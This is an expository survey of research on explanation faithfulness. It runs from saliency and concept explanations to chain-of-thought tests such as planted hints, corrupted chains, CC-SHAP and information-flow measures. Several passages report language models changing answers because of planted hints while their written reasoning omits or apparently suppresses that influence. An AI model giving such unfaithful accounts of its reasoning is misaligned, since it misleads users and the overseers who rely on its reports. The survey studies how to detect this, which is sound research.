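Jacovi next defined a successful explanation by its effect on the reader. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) call an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent picture of the AI, meaning one that further observations of its behaviour do not contradict. Faithfulness is then "useful but not necessary", since it is only one way to reach such a picture. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct.

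To find out where explanations go wrong, Jacovi and colleagues list what people look for in an explanation of behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, and a hidden bump threw it off the road. The sign and the dirt are causes that shaped the car's representation of the world, in this case "the limit is 50". The bump is an outside cause that had no effect on that representation. People also compare what happened with a contrasting case, such as the same road with a clean camera. If an explanation omits one of these parts, readers tend to fill it in themselves and may guess wrong.

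Highlights omit two of these parts. Suppose a model rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the highlight marks "Mexican". The reader cannot tell whether the model treated the word as a nationality or a kind of food, or whether replacing it with "Indian" or "fish" would have changed the result. Jacovi and colleagues recommend supplying the missing parts and letting people question the system so they can correct wrong guesses. The examples are hypothetical, but they show how an accurate highlight can still give readers false expectations.

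This standard is looser than aligned faithfulness, which still required causal accuracy. Someone who believes that a merge sort program uses bubble sort will never see an output that contradicts the belief, so the explanation that led to it may count as successful by this definition. Coherence also depends on how thoroughly people look for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough.

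In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues then tested whether people read heat maps as intended. They showed 100 crowd workers sentences from Wikipedia with each word coloured to indicate its importance to a fact-checking model. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. In principle, only that word's colour should affect the rating. For 64 of the workers the colours were random, and for the other 36 they came from SHAP, a common method for computing importance scores.

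The colours of neighbouring words changed the ratings. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left, so it is not settled which neighbour has the influence. The effects were small. In the random-colour experiment, the test statistic for a word's own colour was 581, while none for its neighbours exceeded 1.5. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a "proof of existence" for one setting, and it is enough to show that even a perfectly faithful heat map can give people a slightly wrong idea of the scores it displays.

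### Correct reasoning and useful explanations

A language model's explanation is often a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset for testing automatic checkers of such reasoning. It has 1,002 answers from three language models, divided into 3,360 steps. Annotators labelled whether each step was relevant, whether Wikipedia passages supported its factual claims and whether it followed logically from the steps before. If a model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, its conclusion that Texas has more is logically correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

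Only 200 of the answers passed on every step. Of all the answers, 77% had at least one step that the passages did not fully support, and 19% contained a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true, so the 77% figure overstates the number of factual errors.

None of these labels concerns faithfulness. If a model reached its answer by a crude shortcut and then wrote a flawless argument for it, the argument would pass, while an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail. The folk-concepts paper had distinguished explaining why an AI behaved as it did from justifying the behaviour as correct, and had addressed only explanation. REVEAL measures justification, so a high score is not evidence that a chain of thought describes how the model reached its answer.

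Jacovi returned to explanations of models in *ConSim* (2025), a paper led by Antonin Poché. *ConSim* scores explanations that describe a model's internal workings through concepts, each presented as a short list of words. The score is simulatability, which is how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Human observers are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. The observer first gets a description of the task and, in some settings, the model's main concepts. It may then see examples with the model's predictions. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs on new texts without explanations of those texts, since these could give away the answer. The punctuation maps in the 2020 thought experiment could have passed a prediction test that way.

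Testing about 24,500 experimental settings with the method cost roughly $7. It produced similar rankings of explanation methods with three different observers. With GPT-4o-mini as the observer, singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical way of finding concepts, ranked last, below giving no explanation, although it does well on several older metrics. Poché and colleagues note that there is no proof human observers would produce the same ranking.

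In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg warned that an explanation's usefulness to people is no evidence of its faithfulness. ConSim is consistent with that warning, because it presents simulatability as a measure of usefulness and compares it with separate metrics of faithfulness and complexity. Methods that scored well on simulatability tended to be more faithful and less complex. Poché and colleagues write that the score appears to be a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, but they leave open exactly where it falls between them. The paper on social attribution had already noted that simulatability will not necessarily reveal a dominant selector, and the folk-concepts paper treats it as a partial test of coherence that catches contradictions only in the final decision.

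Whether the score measures usefulness is now also in doubt. In the original ConSim experiments, explanations made no clear difference when the observer could see the real category names, apparently because it solved the task itself and ignored the concepts. Replacing names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" was meant to prevent this. In a follow-up without Jacovi, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reproduced the broad ranking but found problems in both versions of the test.

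When the classes had their real names, an observer that saw no examples and no explanations scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The model had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score only 0.5. To score above 0.7, the observer must have matched the model on at least 40% of its mistakes. When the names were hidden, an "explanation" that only revealed them, for example by listing "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0, beat every real concept method, though it told the observer nothing about how the model works. Poché and colleagues do not conclude that observers never use explanations, and the gains from explanations were clearer on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. They recommend testing more of the model's errors, using several observers and including the name-revealing baseline in every comparison.

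## Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought reads like a record of how a language model reached its answer. Researchers who ask whether it is one usually start from the 2020 definition of faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition directly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) also adopts it, but credits it jointly to Jacovi and Goldberg, Ribeiro and colleagues, and the 1985 book on mathematical logic, an odd reference that is still being cited.

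Some papers cite Jacovi and Goldberg more loosely. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, cite the 2020 paper for the idea that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible traces. The closest remark in the 2020 paper, that one counterexample can refute an explanation method, is about running tests, not reading explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that faithfulness has several valid definitions, depending on how one measures it. Their complaint was closer to the opposite, that the field had no standard definition. If there are several valid definitions, two tests that disagree may both be right, but on the 2020 view at least one of them measures faithfulness badly or measures something else.

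### Planted hints and corrupted chains

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the suggested answer is A. If the model switches to A and its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the chain has left out something that changed the answer. The test fits the 2020 guidelines fairly well. The researchers know one cause of the answer because they added the hint themselves, and they have to decide only whether the chain mentions it, not whether the reasoning sounds right.

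In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both were leading models then but have since been replaced by newer ones. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. They acknowledged the hints 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, so a low rate is not inherent to chains of thought. The highest rate came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later model from the makers of R1.

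Young also searched for words that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

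Lanham and colleagues altered the chain instead of the question. Their four tests are still in use:

- Early answering cuts the chain short and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain and lets the model continue.
- The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots.

In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the 24% in its chain was changed to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% even though 7.2% was slightly closer, so it was evidently following its chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions as a whole, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In the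 easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without a chain, so it hardly needed one.

These results come from a single 2023 model with 175 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues considered none of the tests conclusive on its own. If the answer changes in a test, the written reasoning affected it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in two ways and describe one of them truthfully.

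### Self-consistency and the inner process

All these tests change some text and compare the model's outputs, without examining the computation that produces them. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore argue that the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A model could use one process to answer and another to explain and still give consistent outputs, just as the two sorting programs give identical results by different steps. Passing many tests would not rule this out, since the next edit might expose a contradiction.

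Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 open models and 5 tasks, with 100 examples per task, to show that the tests do not all measure the same thing. The table shows the percentage of chains that passed for two of the models on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs.

| Test | A chain passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | the answer stays the same or the chain mentions the hint | 1 | 100 |
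| Early answering | the answer changes | 53 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | the answer changes | 58 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | the answer changes | 57 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | the answer stays the same | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gave the same answer after nearly every edit. It therefore scored as perfectly faithful on tests where the answer should stay the same and as completely unfaithful on tests where it should change.

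Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits to the question. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word contributes to an output by hiding many different combinations of words. CC-SHAP computes these contributions for the answer and for every word of the explanation, puts them on a common scale and averages those for the explanation. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

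CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖e‖)

Here aⱼ is the contribution of input word *j* to the answer and eⱼ is its average contribution to the explanation. Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The score is 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46, whereas identical lists would score 1. On three of the five tasks, no model averaged more than 0.35, and only GPT-2 reached that score. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than the other tests but still measures only self-consistency.

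They also hold that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but it is doubtful that the kind CC-SHAP measures is necessary. Suppose a model's answer to a question depends on the word "not". A truthful explanation will still name the people and places in the question, so those words will contribute much more to the explanation than they did to the answer. Agreement between outputs is not always necessary either, because a model that answers two wordings of a question for different reasons should explain the two answers differently. A contradiction counts against an explanation when the explanation implied something false about the model's behaviour, for instance that the answer would be the same without the professor's opinion.

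Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to train models for this kind of consistency. For chains of thought, they would edit the prompt to change the factors that a chain presents as decisive, then check whether the answer responds as the chain implies. A consistent pair of responses scores 0 and an inconsistent one −1, and the model is trained to raise its average score. They argue that a model that explains its own behaviour consistently would be easier to audit, though perhaps less accurate. Because a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, they would combine this training with ordinary training for helpfulness.

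The proposal is compatible with Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because explanations that reliably predict behaviour would be valuable even if they misdescribed the steps inside the model. But once developers train on a consistency test, passing it becomes weaker evidence of anything other than consistency, as happened with the scores based on removing highlighted words.

### Incomplete explanations and false ones

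Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept the 2020 definition but argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. They ran the test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of hint: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours an answer, an answer placed in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, whatever the model, task or kind of hint.

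They then ran two other tests on these failing chains. The first replaced the chain with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The second, from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn the content of one step, then checks whether its answer changes. A chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way passed.

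A chain can pass both tests and still mislead. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B. Replacing the argument with dots would change the answer, but a reader still would not learn why the model argued for B. Zaman and Srivastava measured the hint's effect through the chain by removing the professor's hint from the prompt but keeping the chain the model had written under its influence. The probability of the hinted answer rose. So chains that never mention the hint can carry part of its effect, which shows that the reasoning influences the answer but not that it discloses what influenced the model.

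Their case for incompleteness rests mainly on sampling more chains. If a model leaves out the hint only because an explanation has to be selective, some of its other attempts should include it. They calculate the chance that at least one of *k* chains does:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of sampled chains that led to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the result is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. With the professor's hint, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, extra samples made almost no difference to these three models. For Qwen3 32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, extra samples raised the score with all three hints.

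A user reads only one chain, though. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, whatever the question, sixteen chains would be enough to reach 0.9, but a user reading one chain would see no mention of the hint about seven times in eight.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and reply that the score rises steadily with *k*, and does so for only one kind of hint. The steady rise proves little, because the score can never fall as *k* grows. The flat results for the other hints could reflect a very low rate of mentions. If one chain in 200 mentioned the metadata, sixteen chains would still give a score below 0.08. The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its judgments by hand, only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and such errors raise the score as they accumulate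 over sixteen attempts. It also missed most of the real mentions, which lowers the score.

They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, unlike metadata or black squares. Young's results do not fit this well, because hints that appealed to a user's or an expert's opinion were among the least acknowledged, with a rate of 53.9%. However, Young's automatic judges barely agreed with each other about those hints, so that ranking is uncertain.

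The distinction is also relevant to the 2020 "unicorn" argument, which rules out complete explanations but not accurate, incomplete ones. A chain that omits the hint could be accurate but incomplete. But the omission matters because the hint changed the answer. Someone who reads an argument for B will assume that the model chose B because of that argument. By the standard of aligned faithfulness, the omission is therefore misleading, even if the model used every step it wrote down.

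### Expert labels and constructed cases

Parcalabescu and Frank followed the 2020 rule against human judgement and ran no human study. Shen and colleagues instead had two experts in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 chains from four models, and the experts judged over 300 of them unfaithful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning cannot be observed, so the experts looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but this was after they had discussed the disputed cases and discarded those they could not resolve. Their agreement also does not show that the labels are correct, because neither expert could see the process they were judging.

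Some of the signs of unfaithfulness are really signs of bad reasoning. The experts labeled about 58% of the unfaithful chains that way because their steps did not connect properly. A chain that accurately described a model's bad reasoning could receive the same label. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the labels closely track whether the answer is correct. In the released data, the experts marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers.

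Angdembay and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores match the labels. They used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. A score based only on whether the answer was wrong got 0.70. A score based on how the model's confidence changed when steps were removed one at a time got 0.35, worse than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, asked to read and rate the chains, did best with 0.78. This may be because people and language models can both spot unfaithful reasoning, or because both respond to how the reasoning looks, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

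Cases where the cause of the answer is known are better evidence. Angdembay and colleagues also used hints to create chains of reasoning, which they labelled by whether the hint had changed the answer. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had answered E to an algebra question. Given a hint towards the correct answer, B, it wrote a sound-looking derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The step-removal score again tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found related scores below chance on cases built so that the right labels were known. This is likely because a model that can solve a problem recovers the answer when a step is missing, while one that has merely argued towards an answer may not.

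The expert labels may still capture something real. Angdembay and colleagues trained detectors on the models' internal activations for hinted chains, and in some settings these detectors also identified chains that the experts had marked as unfaithful. Hinted cases show only whether a chain omits the cause that the researchers planted. Expert labels cover ordinary chains but show only that a chain looks suspicious.

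Researchers can look inside a model, as Parcalabescu and Frank wanted, while it solves arithmetic problems whose necessary steps are known. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) reports that models had not yet computed the answer by the end of the question, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote the chain of thought. This is good evidence of faithful reasoning in controlled arithmetic, but weaker evidence about questions that a model can answer from memory or from a hint.

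### Newer measures and whether they agree

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information from the prompt *P* reaches the answer *A* through the chain *C* or bypasses it. They require three properties of a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency means that the chain is enough to work out the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the chain is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
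- Necessity means that changing the chain changes the answer.

Sufficiency means the same as in ERASER, except that it applies to a chain of reasoning instead of a highlight, and a separate model works out the answer. A chain lacks completeness if it fails the hint test, and it lacks necessity if the model could replace it with dots without changing its answer.

One of their measures of necessity compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain:

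KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

A large KL-Nec value means that hiding the chain of thought changes the answer probabilities a lot. To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B in 54.3%, so they took Qwen to be more faithful. KL-Nec gave the opposite ranking. Gradient-based measures gave the expected one, and Jia and colleagues prefer those measures.

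The check is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because a coin toss would order two models correctly half the time. It is also weak evidence against KL-Nec. The reference ranking depends on hint acknowledgement, which Zaman and Srivastava do not accept as a measure of faithfulness. A model that openly copies the hint may have little need of its chain of thought, in which case KL-Nec would be right about necessity.

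If all these measures captured the same quality, training a model to do better on one should also improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure and trained the model towards the best-scoring one. In one version they also trained it away from the worst. The study is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

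Training on the unlearning test carried over best to the other measures, improving them in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' corruption tests improved another of them in only 45 of 72 comparisons on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second, when 36 would be expected if gains and losses were equally likely. On the first dataset, training on the corruption test that carried over best to unlearning raised the unlearning score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

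Part of the conflict arises because a model scores well on adding mistakes if its answer changes when its chain is altered, but scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same. A faithful model should do well on both, since its answer depends on the meaning of the chain and not its wording. But a model can also do better on paraphrasing if its answer depends less on the chain, which is how GPT-2 scored 100%.
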